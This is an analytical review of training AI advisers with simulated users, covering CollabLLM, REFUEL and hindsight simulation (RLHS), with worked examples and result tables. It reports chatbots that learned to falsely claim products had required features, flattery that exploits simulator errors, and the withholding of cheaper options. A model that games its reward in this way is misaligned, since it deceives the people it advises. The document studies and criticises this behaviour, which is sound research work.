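5. Average the three scores to get the candidate's multi-turn reward.
6. Rank the candidates and store the ranking as training data.
7. Add the best candidate and the simulated user's response to it to the conversation, and return to step 2 until the conversation ends.

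Because step 7 keeps only the best candidate, testing four candidates at each of five points takes 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 short conversations, instead of the 1,024 needed to try every combination.

Three training methods then use these rewards. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate conversations built from the highest-scoring replies. DPO pairs each top reply with a lower-scoring alternative. PPO uses the multi-turn reward directly as the reply's score, so it doesn't require training a separate reward model.

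GPT-4o wrote the assistant's side of the data for SFT and the first round of DPO, about 500 conversations per task. Wu and colleagues then continued training with the small model as the assistant in the simulations, using PPO or more DPO. In this second stage, the reward for a reply depends on how well the small model continues the conversation. This matters because a clarifying question is worth asking only if the assistant can use the answer, and GPT-4o may be able to use information that a much smaller model would not use well.

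### A question that drives people away

The earlier example of the person with back pain can be worked through with invented scores. If the adviser answers immediately, three simulated futures score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, an average of 0.4. If it asks about an injury first, three simulated futures score 0.7, 0.4 and 0.7, an average of 0.6. Asking has the higher multi-turn reward, so training makes the adviser more likely to ask.

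Three futures per reply is a small sample. If scores vary this much and asking is truly better by 0.2, the direct answer would still score higher about 8% of the time. These errors go in both directions, so more simulations can average them out.

Suppose, though, that 40% of real people close the window when a chatbot answers their question with another question, and get nothing from the conversation. Asking is then worth 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.36, less than 0.4, so the ranking reverses. Running more simulations with a user who never leaves would only make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

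Asking is better only if more than two-thirds of people stay (0.4 / 0.6). Each further question that loses people raises the average that the remaining conversations need to beat an immediate answer. If each question loses 20% of the people who are left, 64% remain after two, and that average must be more than 0.625.

CollabLLM's simulated user understates the drawbacks of asking questions. It can end a conversation only when it has what it wants or decides that the assistant can't help. Its prompt also instructs it to begin with vague requests and, if the assistant asks for details, to "provide the necessary information". The assistant therefore always has a reason to ask and can expect an answer. If the simulator produced conversations that people abandon out of impatience, the formula would handle them correctly by giving them low scores.

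*One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026), a test of when models should ask for clarification, subtracts a penalty for each question from the reward for success. One model, K2-Think V2, succeeded fairly often but still ended with a strongly negative reward because it took too many turns. A fixed penalty only roughly approximates users' impatience, and a developer would need data from people to know how large to make it.

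### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on three tasks: writing a document, solving coding problems and solving hard maths problems. They compared it with the original model, both with and without a prompt telling it to ask questions and be proactive. The table shows the version whose training ended with DPO in live simulations. BLEU measures how much of the finished document's wording matches the reference article.

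| Task and measure | Original model | Prompted to ask | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: BLEU | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46.0 | 62.0 | 92.0 |
| Coding: programs that pass the tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Coding: interactivity | 22.0 | 33.7 | 52.0 |
| Maths: correct solutions | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| Maths: interactivity | 44.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |

The paper reports average relative gains of 18.5% for task performance and 46.3% for interactivity over the best baseline. The interactivity figure is slightly too high because, for maths, the paper used the original model's score of 44.0 as the baseline instead of the prompted model's 46.0. With 46.0 as the maths baseline, the average gain is about 44%. CollabLLM also wrote about 13% less text per conversation.

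The gains in task performance are small in absolute terms. On the 200 maths problems, the prompted model solved 25 and CollabLLM solved 33, a difference that chance could easily produce. The results are more convincing taken together, because all four trained versions (SFT, PPO and the two kinds of DPO) beat the prompted model on all three tasks. But even after training, the model failed more than 80% of the maths and coding problems.

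Interactivity rose much more, and the training encouraged this directly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored interactivity under instructions to give the top mark only to an assistant that "asks all relevant questions", and the training reward also included a judge's rating of engagement. The increase therefore shows that training changed how the model talks, but it is weak evidence that users would be better off.

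Wu and colleagues also gave the version trained on coding a set of questions about short stories, some of them ambiguous. It asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 16% for the original model and 15% for GPT-4o. It also asked on 28% of the clear ones, compared with 10% for the original model. It had learned to ask more often, but was only a little better at telling when a question was needed. With a simulated user who always answers, an unnecessary question adds only a few tokens.

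### What the human study tested

Wu and colleagues then had 201 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction with one of the three assistants. The workers didn't know which assistant they were using. They rated the interaction every three exchanges, then rated the document and the overall experience at the end, all from 1 to 10.

The paper reports that CollabLLM raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, compared with the original model. The 17.6 appears to be a difference in percentage points, since 56.9% of people who worked with CollabLLM rated their document "very good" and 39.3% of those who worked with the original model did. Ratings of the original model fell in the middle of the conversation, while ratings of CollabLLM rose.

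CollabLLM's advantage in ratings nearly disappears when it is compared with the model prompted to ask questions. Microsoft's blog post *CollabLLM* reports gains over the best baseline of 0.12 points for document quality and 0.14 points for the interaction, with 129 seconds saved. If the 201 people were split evenly, each assistant had about 67. Even if ratings within a group had a standard deviation of only 1 point, chance alone would typically move the difference between two groups by about 0.17. The study therefore supports the claim that people preferred an assistant that asks questions, but not the claim that training on simulated futures satisfied them more than a prompt telling the model to ask. The time saved is better evidence for training, since people spent 15.6% less time with CollabLLM than with the prompted model. One worker complained that the prompted model "asked me the same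 questions over and over."

Participants in the study had to complete at least eight exchanges to finish the task, and the instructions asked them to engage thoughtfully, for example by answering the assistant's questions. They had also written answers to at least six planning questions about their document beforehand, so they had material ready when the assistant asked. These rules are sensible for a paid writing study, but they encourage participants to keep answering questions, as simulated users do. The study therefore can't show whether the ranking would reverse with people who are free to leave.

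Also, the task was writing, and no one had to make a decision based on the assistant's advice. A writer who answers the assistant's question about tone sees the benefit in the next draft, but someone who gets advice on whether to leave a job can benefit only after acting on it. CollabLLM's reward leaves out both the decision and its consequences.

CollabLLM's result is also more favourable to role-playing simulators than some other results. When Suh and colleagues trained an assistant with a role-playing simulator and scored whole conversations, 283 people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one only 51% of the time. The two studies differ in their tasks, their rewards and how they assign credit, so it's unclear which of these explains the difference in results.

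### Other ways to assign credit

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, use a method called REFUEL, in which Llama-3.1-70B writes the user's messages. A ready-made reward model scores the finished conversation. To assign credit, the program picks one turn at random, goes back to it, has the adviser write a second reply, y′, in place of the first, y, and lets both conversations run to the end. The difference between the final scores, r and r′, is an unbiased estimate of how much better y was than y′. Training then adjusts the model so that

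(1/η) × [ln(new(y) / old(y)) − ln(new(y′) / old(y′))] ≈ r − r′

where old and new are the probabilities of each reply before and after the update, and η sets the size of the step. With η = 1 and final scores of 0.7 and 0.5, the odds of y relative to y′ rise by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22. A single pair of futures is a noisy comparison. In the back-pain example, two of the nine possible pairings favour answering at once. But the nine differences average exactly 0.2, the true advantage in that example, so the noise cancels over many conversations.

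REFUEL also trains on conversations that the current version of the model has had itself. Many developers instead train only the last reply of old conversations, so the model never practises dealing with the results of its own earlier messages. In Gao and colleagues' simulated test, which involved no people, GPT-4 compared each model's replies with those of the untrained Llama-3-8B. REFUEL's win rate rose from 55% at the first turn to 59% at the fifth, while that of a version of DPO trained on older conversations fell from 57% to 49%. Each figure comes from 500 conversations, so differences of 2 or 3 points mean little. REFUEL also did better than its rivals in another test, where the user's questions came from existing logs and stayed the same whatever the model said. Some of its advantage therefore doesn't depend on how a user reacts.

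Like CollabLLM, REFUEL compares two replies at the same point in a conversation and simulates what follows each. Wu and colleagues therefore seem unfair to REFUEL when they include it among earlier methods that, they say, learn only which replies tend to occur in successful conversations. Both methods estimate a reply's effect on a simulated user, and whether it has the same effect on people depends on the simulator.

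Zhang and colleagues reward a single decision, whether to begin with a clarifying question or an answer. They use factual questions that annotators answered differently, often because the question was ambiguous. Each answer is assigned to a simulated user who wants it, and a model trained for the purpose writes that user's response to a clarifying question. The reward is the share of these users who end up with the answer they wanted. If answering directly satisfies one user in three and asking first satisfies two, asking gets the higher reward. If both satisfy everyone, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages pointless questions. When the trained model could choose, it asked a clarifying question about 56% of the time, but it separated ambiguous from clear questions only slightly better than chance (53.7% against 52.1%). The reward is well defined because each simulated user has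 a known right answer, which is rarely the case in personal advice.

Lang and colleagues reward one whole conversation for being better than another, so they don't need a right answer. Their adviser is a teacher, and the simulated user is a student with a preferred way of learning. The student is a small model fine-tuned on conversations that Google's Gemini wrote. Gemini also compares pairs of complete conversations, and a second small model learns to predict its preferences. In training, the teacher has two conversations about the same topic, and the predicted preference between them is the reward. Another model estimates at each turn how well the conversation is likely to end, and a reply gets credit if it leads to a better outcome than estimated.

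Gemini preferred the resulting teacher to one trained on single replies 72% of the time for a 770-million-parameter model and more than 90% of the time for a larger one. Because Gemini both wrote the original conversations and judged the results, these figures show only that the training matched Gemini's preferences, which Lang and colleagues acknowledge was the aim. An advantage of their simulated student over CollabLLM's user is that a teacher trained with it can learn that ignoring what someone wants may end the conversation. In one sample conversation, the student ends the lesson after the teacher refuses its request for a different teaching style.

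Newer methods rely more on the simulated user's reactions to judge the assistant's replies. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, the reward is the simulator's rating of the assistant, averaged over the turns of the conversation. Assistants trained this way satisfied more items on checklists for real users' tasks than assistants trained on an outside judge's ratings, and the training took less computation. A question that annoys the simulated user lowers the average at once, but better replies later can make up for it. *MIMESIS* keeps a reward for completing the task and also turns the simulator's private thoughts and reactions into coaching notes on individual replies. The assistant learns from these notes in training but never sees them during a conversation. Both methods would teach an adviser how much a question burdens the user only if the simulator loses patience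 when people do.

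## Rewarding advice by its simulated consequences

CollabLLM's simulations stop two turns after the reply they score, but most effects of advice on a person come after the conversation ends. Liang and colleagues simulate further ahead with reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), in which the simulated user makes a decision, learns how it turned out and only then judges the adviser.

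One of their shopping conversations shows why the timing of a rating matters. A customer needs a television with 8K resolution (a very sharp picture) and can choose among three that cost $1,021, $1,486 and $1,816. The customer sees only the prices. The chatbot's instructions also list the features, and none of the three has 8K. The chatbot still says the two cheaper ones do, and the customer picks the one for $1,021, glad to save $465. The customer will probably give a high rating at this moment (foresight feedback) and a low one after switching on the television (hindsight feedback).

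### What a false claim earns

Liang and colleagues define the two kinds of value mathematically. In simplified form,

foresight value = Σₛ b(s | c) × U(s, c)
hindsight value = Σₛ P(s) × U(s, c)

Here c is the conversation and s is a possible state of the world, such as "this television has 8K". U(s, c) is how well the customer fares in that state, given what they decide to do after the conversation. The two values differ only in the probability they use for each state. The foresight value uses b(s | c), which is how likely the customer thinks the state is after talking to the chatbot. The hindsight value uses P(s), which comes from a separate world model that predicts outcomes and is not given the conversation.

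Suppose the customer values a suitable television at 1, an unsuitable one at −1 and no purchase at 0. After the false claim, the customer is 95% sure that the television has 8K, so the foresight value is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−1) = 0.9. The hindsight value is −1, because the television does not have 8K. If the chatbot admits that none of the three is suitable, the customer buys nothing and both values are 0. Training therefore rewards the lie if it uses foresight feedback and punishes it if it uses hindsight feedback.

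An adviser can raise its foresight score by improving the customer's situation or the customer's opinion of it, and the second is often easier. Liang and colleagues treat this as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

### From a conversation to a training pair

The shopping task covers ten kinds of product, such as televisions, laptops and refrigerators. Each product has eight features, and for each feature the chatbot's instructions say that it is present, say that it is absent or leave it unspecified. The training data come from the following steps:

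1. A program generates three options with prices and gives the simulated customer one feature it must have. In some scenarios the customer also wants the lowest price.
2. The simulated customer, played by Llama-3.1-70B, talks to the chatbots of two shops that sell the same kind of product.
3. It reasons about each conversation and then chooses one of the three options or none.
4. It learns the outcome, for example that the television it bought does not have 8K.
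5. It says which shop's service it found more satisfactory.
6. The preferred and the rejected conversation form a training pair. The developers use the pairs directly for DPO, or train a reward model on them for PPO.

For comparison, Liang and colleagues trained the same chatbots on pairs collected without step 4. They call this version RLHF, although its feedback also comes from Llama rather than people. The simulated results are therefore a comparison of two kinds of simulated feedback.

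Step 4 has two variants. With partial hindsight, the customer learns only about the product it bought, as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, it gets full information about all options.

To measure the results, Liang and colleagues calculate each customer's true utility with a fixed rule:

- 0 if the customer buys nothing
- −1 if the product lacks the required feature
- 1 if the product has the feature and the customer doesn't mind the price
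- the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, if the customer does mind

If two televisions have 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, a price-conscious customer who buys the dearer one gets 1,438 / 1,860 = 0.77.

### Satisfaction and true utility

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B on 1,200 test scenarios. Both measures run from −1 to 1.

| Training | Customer's satisfaction | True utility |
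|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| DPO, oracle hindsight | 0.33 | 0.23 |

A purchase can lower a customer's utility by at most 1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that did not meet their need. Customers still gave the chatbot almost perfect ratings. PPO left customers worse off than DPO did when feedback was immediate. A third training method, SimPO, followed the same pattern, with a utility of −0.49 with immediate feedback and 0.16 with hindsight.

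A utility of 0.18 is a large improvement but still low. If each option was equally likely to have the required feature, lack it or leave it unspecified, at least one of the three options would be suitable in about 70% of scenarios, so a perfect adviser would score about 0.70. The hindsight-trained chatbots avoided most of the harm but were not especially good at finding the right product.

In a separate test, Liang and colleagues replaced the 70-billion-parameter world model with the chatbot's own 7-billion-parameter model, which simulates outcomes less accurately. With PPO, the true utility was 0.12 instead of 0.18, a difference that could be noise. Training with the less accurate hindsight still worked much better than training without hindsight.

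*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the same group, examined what the chatbots had learned from immediate feedback. It used 3,600 shopping scenarios in which the cheapest product had the required feature, lacked it or had no information about it. Before training on immediate feedback, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of the cases where it had been told that the product lacked the feature, and in 20.9% of the cases where it had no information. After training, these rates rose to 67.9% and 84.5%.

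The researchers also estimated what the model "believed" about the feature from the probabilities it gave to the answers to a multiple-choice question. These estimates had changed much less than the model's claims. This suggests that the training made what the model told the customer depend less on what it had read, rather than making it confused about the products.

The effects also extended beyond shopping. Liang and colleagues used HaluEval, a test in which a model judges whether a text contains made-up information, to compare Llama-3-8B before and after shopping training.

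| Type of text | Untrained | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Dialogue | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The questions have yes-or-no answers, so the model trained on immediate feedback was close to guessing on two of the three. Hindsight training gained only 1 to 4 points over the untrained model, so its main benefit on this test was avoiding the losses from training on immediate feedback.

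### The test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people in the US shop with Llama-3-8B. Half used a version trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained on partial hindsight, both with DPO. Each person received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask about the feature or the price, or decide whether to buy. They rated the chatbot after deciding. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again. Finally, buyers could keep the product or return it, and the researchers used these choices to calculate a regret rate.

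| Chatbot trained on | First rating (1–5) | Hindsight rating (1–5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Partial hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots equally well until they found out what they had bought. Their first ratings correlated significantly with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback (p = 0.47). A developer who collected only first ratings of the second chatbot could not have told which conversations had helped.

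This is good evidence that training with simulated hindsight can help real people, since the chatbot never saw any feedback from them. But the study used only ten scenarios, and the chatbots' replies were written in advance, so groups of ten people read the same text. The reported p-value for true utility, 4 × 10⁻⁸, is roughly what a test gives if it treats all 200 people as independent observations. The hindsight-trained chatbot did better in most of the ten scenarios, which is reassuring, but ten scenarios can't support a p-value that small. Similarly, the drop in false claims from 80% to 0% is a drop from eight of the ten scenarios to none.

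The participants' first rating of 3.74 converts to 0.37 on the scale from −1 to 1, whereas simulated customers gave 0.95 to the chatbot trained with DPO on immediate feedback. The two ratings are only roughly comparable, because the participants rated a Llama 3 chatbot and the simulated customers rated a Llama 2 chatbot. But they suggest that false good news pleased the simulated customers far more than it pleased people. If so, training on a simulator's immediate ratings may exaggerate how quickly real users' immediate ratings would teach a chatbot to give false good news.

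The participants also had little reason to care. They received $1.10 for about five minutes, spent none of their own money and worked from a requirement the researchers gave them. Someone buying their own television might check the box before paying.

### Which outcomes the customer never learns

Partial hindsight can reveal a false promise but not every false statement. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks but could not see the prices. The $950 and $770 models both had adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight had no information about the racks on a third model, which cost $584. It recommended the $950 model as "the only option that meets your requirement". The customer bought it and, because it had the right racks, knew of no reason to complain.

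The paper describes this as withholding information, but the claim that only one model qualified is also false. The mistake reduced the customer's utility only from 1 to 0.81 (770 / 950). Under the utility rule, overpaying usually lowers utility by a fraction of a point, while buying the wrong item instead of the right one lowers it by 2. This may be why oracle hindsight, which would have revealed the cheaper dishwasher, raised the average utility by only 0.05 or 0.06.

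A customer who is told that nothing in the shop is suitable buys nothing and gets no further information, even if the chatbot was wrong. People who bought nothing in the human study also got no further information. This gap could matter more in other kinds of advice. Someone with back pain who follows bad advice to wait will notice when the pain gets worse, but someone who gives up running on overcautious advice may never find out that they could have carried on. Hindsight feedback will tend to penalize reckless advice more than overcautious advice, because the consequences of caution are harder to see.

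### Where the adviser's words still have influence

Liang and colleagues argue that an adviser cannot manipulate a simulated outcome. The world model predicts the outcome without taking the conversation as input, so a false claim about a television has no effect on whether the simulated television has 8K. They add that errors in the world model don't depend on the adviser's output, so the adviser has no incentive to exploit them.

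The argument is right about the adviser's claims. But U(s, c) also depends on the conversation c, because the customer decides what to do after talking to the adviser. Liang and colleagues intend this, since advice is supposed to change what people do. In their theory, the conversation may affect the result only through the person's behaviour. In training, however, a language model simulates that behaviour, and the theory doesn't ensure that its decisions are realistic.

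In the earlier back-pain example, simulated users who followed advice too readily made the demanding exercise programme look better than the daily walk. This would still happen even if simulated users rated the advice with perfect hindsight, because every one who did the exercises would truthfully report that their back was better. The adviser would then learn to recommend a programme that most real people abandon.

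In RLHS, the simulated customer compares the two shops after reading both the conversation and the outcome, so a warm apology or a confident explanation could still influence its judgement. The effect is probably small in the shopping task, where the judgement depends mostly on the outcome.

An adviser can learn to recommend actions whose results the world model overestimates, even though it can't change the model's predictions. Suppose leaving a job has an average value of −0.2 for the people who ask, and staying has an average value of 0.1, but the world model predicts 0.3 for leaving. An adviser that persuades everyone to leave would then get the most reward without making any false claims about the outcome. In the shopping task, an error about one television's resolution wouldn't help the adviser across scenarios, because the next scenario has different products.

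A world model that is informative at the start of training may not stay informative once the trained model has changed what it proposes. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) found an example of this in a task that has little in common with personal advice. It trained a model to propose AI research ideas and rewarded it with another model's predictions of how well the ideas would work. The predicting model was regularly updated with the results of real experiments. After 96 steps of training, the updated version put pairs of proposals in the right order 61% of the time. The original version, scoring the same proposals, was right 46% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

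AI systems can also learn more from simulated consequences than from real ones. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training*, a 2025 paper on training AI systems to do office work, compared training in real software with training in a language model's imitation of it. The model trained in the imitation scored higher on tasks involving two applications (64.7 against 60.8) and three (34.5 against 28.6). The real software returned only short, fixed error messages, while the imitation explained problems, such as a meeting that overlapped with a lunch break. A simulated patient could similarly explain which part of a plan was too hard to follow, which a real patient may never report. But an office task has a correct result to check the training against, whereas a simulated patient's explanation is useful only if real patients give up for the same reason.

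### What the theorem covers

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight becomes more accurate as the simulation looks further ahead. A simulation has to stop at some point, and anything that happens later is missing from the rating. The theory counts a reward one step later as worth γ times as much, where γ is a number below 1 called the discount factor. If the simulation runs for N steps, the estimated difference between two advisers is off by at most

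γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst possible rewards in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the error is at most 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. For scale, the largest possible difference between two advisers over an unlimited time is 20.

A second result applies this to preferences, using a standard model in which a rater usually prefers the better conversation, with a probability that depends on the difference in value. If one conversation is truly better by 1 point, the rater might prefer it 73% of the time. After 20 simulated steps, the theorem guarantees only that this figure lies between 23% and 96%, so the rater might prefer the worse conversation more often than not. After 50 steps, it lies between 71% and 75%.

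The guarantee is weaker for advice with lasting effects. If each step is a week, a discount of 0.9 gives a reward one year away a weight of about 0.4%, so the long-term effects of leaving a job become nearly irrelevant. A discount of 0.99 gives that reward a weight of 59%, but the simulation then needs more than 760 steps, or over 14 years, to reduce the error to 0.09.

The theorem bounds only the error from stopping the simulation early, and doesn't cover errors from unrealistic simulated steps. It also assumes, as the first version of the paper states, that people judge their past rewards accurately, but someone who has given up a secure job may have good reasons to tell themselves that it was the right decision. Simulating more steps shrinks the error that the theorem covers, but each additional step is another chance for the simulated person to do something that a real person would not.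 A developer can't tell from the formula when a longer simulation starts to make the estimate worse.

### How well the simulated customer matched people

Whether RLHS works outside the simulation therefore depends heavily on how well Llama-3.1-70B, which generates the simulated user's messages, decisions and comparisons, imitates people. Liang and colleagues tested this by having 30 people do the same task for each of ten scenarios from the training data. Participants visited the two shops, bought something or left, and said which shop they preferred. The model's preference matched the majority's in all ten, and its actions matched people's with 95% accuracy.

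The check is encouraging because it covers the decision as well as the rating, and many other checks of simulated users leave out the decision. But with only ten scenarios, a simulator that agreed with the majority 90% of the time would still match it in all ten about 35% of the time. The paper also doesn't report how many decisions the 95% is based on. If the researchers compared the model with the majority's choice for each shop, it matched 19 of only 20 decisions.

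Majority votes also hide disagreement. A scenario in which 16 people prefer the first shop and 14 the second counts the same as one in which all 30 prefer the first. A simulated customer that always sides with the majority will be right in both cases but give the wrong estimate of how much an adviser gains from each reply. Simulated patients in the medical trial had a similar fault, since they nearly always agreed with each other where people were divided.

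The scenarios also leave little room for people to choose differently. If a customer must have 8K and the chatbot says only one television has it, almost anyone playing the customer would buy that television. The agreement shows that Llama understands the instructions and draws the obvious conclusion, but it is weaker evidence about harder decisions.

### Advice without a product table

The shopping outcomes were also unusually easy to simulate. The first version of the paper says that the system gives the customer "ground truth information about the outcome", while a later version describes a world model that simulates it. The difference is small in this task, because the researchers had written a table of every product's features, and simulating the outcome only requires looking up, for example, whether the television has 8K.

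The version of the paper in the proceedings of a 2026 computational linguistics conference adds two tasks with the same structure, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses. Each restaurant or course has eight features that are present, absent or unspecified, and the researchers know what the customer needs. In all three tasks, the adviser can do harm mainly by misreporting a fact, and checking the facts later exposes the harm.

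Nobody can look up whether a person would be happier in a different job, so a world model has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on details of the person's life that a few messages will not contain. The experiment with the smaller world model shows that RLHS tolerates some random mistakes about products, but not that it tolerates a consistent bias, such as a belief that difficult conversations between partners usually end well.

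*Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) simulates much broader consequences than those of a shopping choice. In this proof of concept, a language model projects how advice would affect society, such as what economic policy advice would do to employment or public sentiment, and the projections serve as feedback for training. The paper reports that this improved alignment considerably. The projections rely on what the model has learned about which events tend to follow others, so they may capture well-known side effects that a quick rating would miss. However, they are much harder to verify than a television's resolution, and the adviser would learn any mistakes the model makes about economics.

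Random outcomes create another problem, which the product table avoids. Suppose one adviser recommends an option that works out 80% of the time and another recommends one that works out 60% of the time. If the simulation draws one outcome for each, the first adviser looks better in 32% of comparisons, the second looks better in 12%, and the rest are ties. The worse advice therefore comes out ahead in more than a quarter of the comparisons that aren't ties. Averaging over many simulated outcomes reduces this noise, but a single dramatic failure can still make sound advice look foolish to a rater who has seen the outcome.

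*AdviSD* (2026), which trains a model to advise another AI system on tasks with verifiable results, includes a safeguard against this. After each task, one model reviews the adviser's messages using the result and writes a correction for each. The adviser then learns to give the corrected advice. The instructions prohibit importing "future user facts or hidden verifier answers into earlier advice". Without this rule, corrections made in hindsight would teach the adviser to sound as if it had known the outcome. In the shopping task, a chatbot with no information about a television's resolution should learn to say so instead of guessing the right answer.

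### Real hindsight and its limits

Later papers mostly agree that immediate ratings are a poor guide to the effects of advice, but disagree more about where better feedback should come from. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to serve people's well-being, claims that ratings from a single session favour agreement and reassurance, even when discomfort or disagreement would serve the user better. Simulation isn't the only possible remedy, since a developer can also wait to collect feedback until people know how the advice turned out.

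*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) takes this route, proposing to gather people's judgements of an AI system's help repeatedly over time, aided by data about their behaviour. Its reasoning is close to that of Liang and colleagues. A judgement made during the conversation can mislead when the important information appears only after the person has followed through. Judgements made in real hindsight avoid errors in the simulated person and the simulated world, but they are slow to collect, and bad advice causes harm before anyone reports it.

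The user's next message is a quicker source of real feedback. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a person asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets something else and complains. The method shows the model this complaint and calculates how likely the model would then have been to write each word of its earlier reply. Words that become less likely probably contributed to the problem, and training makes the model less likely to write them. No one has to give a rating, but the feedback covers only what happens during the conversation. The buyer of the wrong television, who thanked the chatbot and left, would therefore count as a success.

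Even with perfect information about consequences, developers have to decide which ones should count. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that developers who train for long-term benefit must say whose welfare they are optimising, over what period and according to which values. In RLHS, developers make these choices when they set the utility rule and the discount factor γ. Changing γ from 0.9 to 0.99, for example, is a judgment about how much of someone's present comfort an adviser should sacrifice for their future.

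It also matters what the outcome is compared with. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) measures regret as what a person lost by following a recommendation. In the study with 200 people, regret meant returning the product. A customer who would have bought the same unsuitable television without advice might return it too, although the chatbot hadn't made things worse. To measure the adviser's contribution, a simulation would need a second run in which the same customer decides without advice, much as participants in uptake experiments decide both before and after the advice.

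The travel study also cites work on recommender systems that distinguishes what tempts users from what serves their long-term interests. A simulated customer with one absolute requirement has almost no temptations. *CustomerSim* (2026), which trains language models to act as retail shoppers, deliberately removes temptations by rewarding a shopper when its final decision fits its persona's constraints. Such shoppers are useful for testing whether a chatbot gives correct information. But a real shopper with the same constraints may still buy a larger television they can't afford, and an adviser that has practised only on disciplined shoppers won't have learned to talk anyone out of such a purchase.

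## What an adviser learns from its simulator's errors

A simulated user that scores an adviser's replies almost correctly before training can still be badly wrong about the adviser's replies after training. Training makes high-scoring replies more common, including those that score highly only because the simulated user overrates them.

Write r for the reward a reply would earn with people and e for the simulator's error. The measured reward is then

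measured reward = r + e

Suppose an adviser gives two kinds of reply. Candid replies are worth 0.6, and the simulated user scores them correctly. Flattering replies are worth 0.4, but the simulated user overrates them by 0.3, so they score 0.7. Training raises the measured reward by making the adviser flatter more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flattering replies | 5% | 100% |
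| Average measured reward | 0.605 | 0.70 |
| Average real reward | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Average error | 0.015 | 0.30 |

The simulated user hasn't changed, but its average error is now twenty times as large. A developer who had compared it with people before training would have found it accurate to within 0.015. They would then have watched the reward climb while the advice got worse.

Random errors are easier to correct than consistent ones. If ten replies are all worth 0.5 and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high on average. With 100 replies, it will be about 0.25 too high. Replacing the top reply's score with a new one removes this exaggeration on average, but rescoring doesn't help when the simulator overrates flattery every time.

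### How large the gap can get

For a reward between 0 and 1, there is a simple limit on the difference between simulated and real results. Suppose that at every user turn, whatever has happened so far, the simulated user's probabilities for the next message differ from a real user's by a total variation distance of at most ε. If the conversation has T user turns, then

| average reward with people − average reward with simulated users | ≤ T × ε

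To see why, suppose a real and a simulated conversation run side by side. A distance of ε means the two users' messages can be drawn so that they match with probability at least 1 − ε. While they match, the adviser sees the same conversation in both and can give the same reply. Each user turn adds at most ε to the chance that the conversations have diverged, so after T turns that chance is at most T × ε. The rewards can differ only if the conversations have diverged, and then by at most 1.

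With five turns and ε = 0.1, T × ε limits the gap to 0.5. The slightly tighter limit 1 − (1 − ε)ᵀ gives 0.41. With ten turns, T × ε reaches 1, which the gap can't exceed anyway.

Comparing two advisers doubles the possible error, because the simulator may overrate one and underrate the other. To be sure that a simulated lead of 0.1 over five turns is real, a developer would need ε below 0.01. Even UserLM differed from real users by 0.067 on one feature alone, the mix of praise, complaint and no feedback that Liu and colleagues measured.

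The limit describes the worst case. Many differences between simulated and real messages, such as spelling, may hardly affect the reward, so the actual gap can be much smaller. But ε has to hold for every conversation the trained adviser might have, and a test on old logs covers only people's conversations with older systems. Suh and colleagues point out that a fine-tuned simulator may write unrealistic messages once the assistant's replies no longer resemble those in the simulator's training data, and that the assistant can then exploit these mistakes.

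The limit also assumes that the rater correctly scores the conversation that took place. If the score can be wrong by up to δ, the gap can reach T × ε + δ.

### One assistant, four simulated users

In May 2026, Suh and colleagues published a controlled experiment on how much the choice of simulated user affects the trained assistant. They started each time from the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and kept the two LLM judges, the scoring instructions and the training method (GRPO) the same. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated conversations with up to five user messages. Only the simulated user changed, and all four versions came from the same 14-billion-parameter model:

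- a role-playing simulator with the prompt from CollabLLM
- the same simulator, but with a real person's opening message
- the same simulator with a real opening and a random persona, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typos
- a fine-tuned simulator, trained on the users' side of about 269,000 conversations from WildChat

They then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of fiction. Each person talked to two anonymous assistants side by side for at least five turns and chose the better reply at each turn. The study compared the untrained assistant with assistants trained on the basic role-playing simulator and on the fine-tuned simulator.

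| Comparison | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-playing simulator vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned vs role-playing simulator | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

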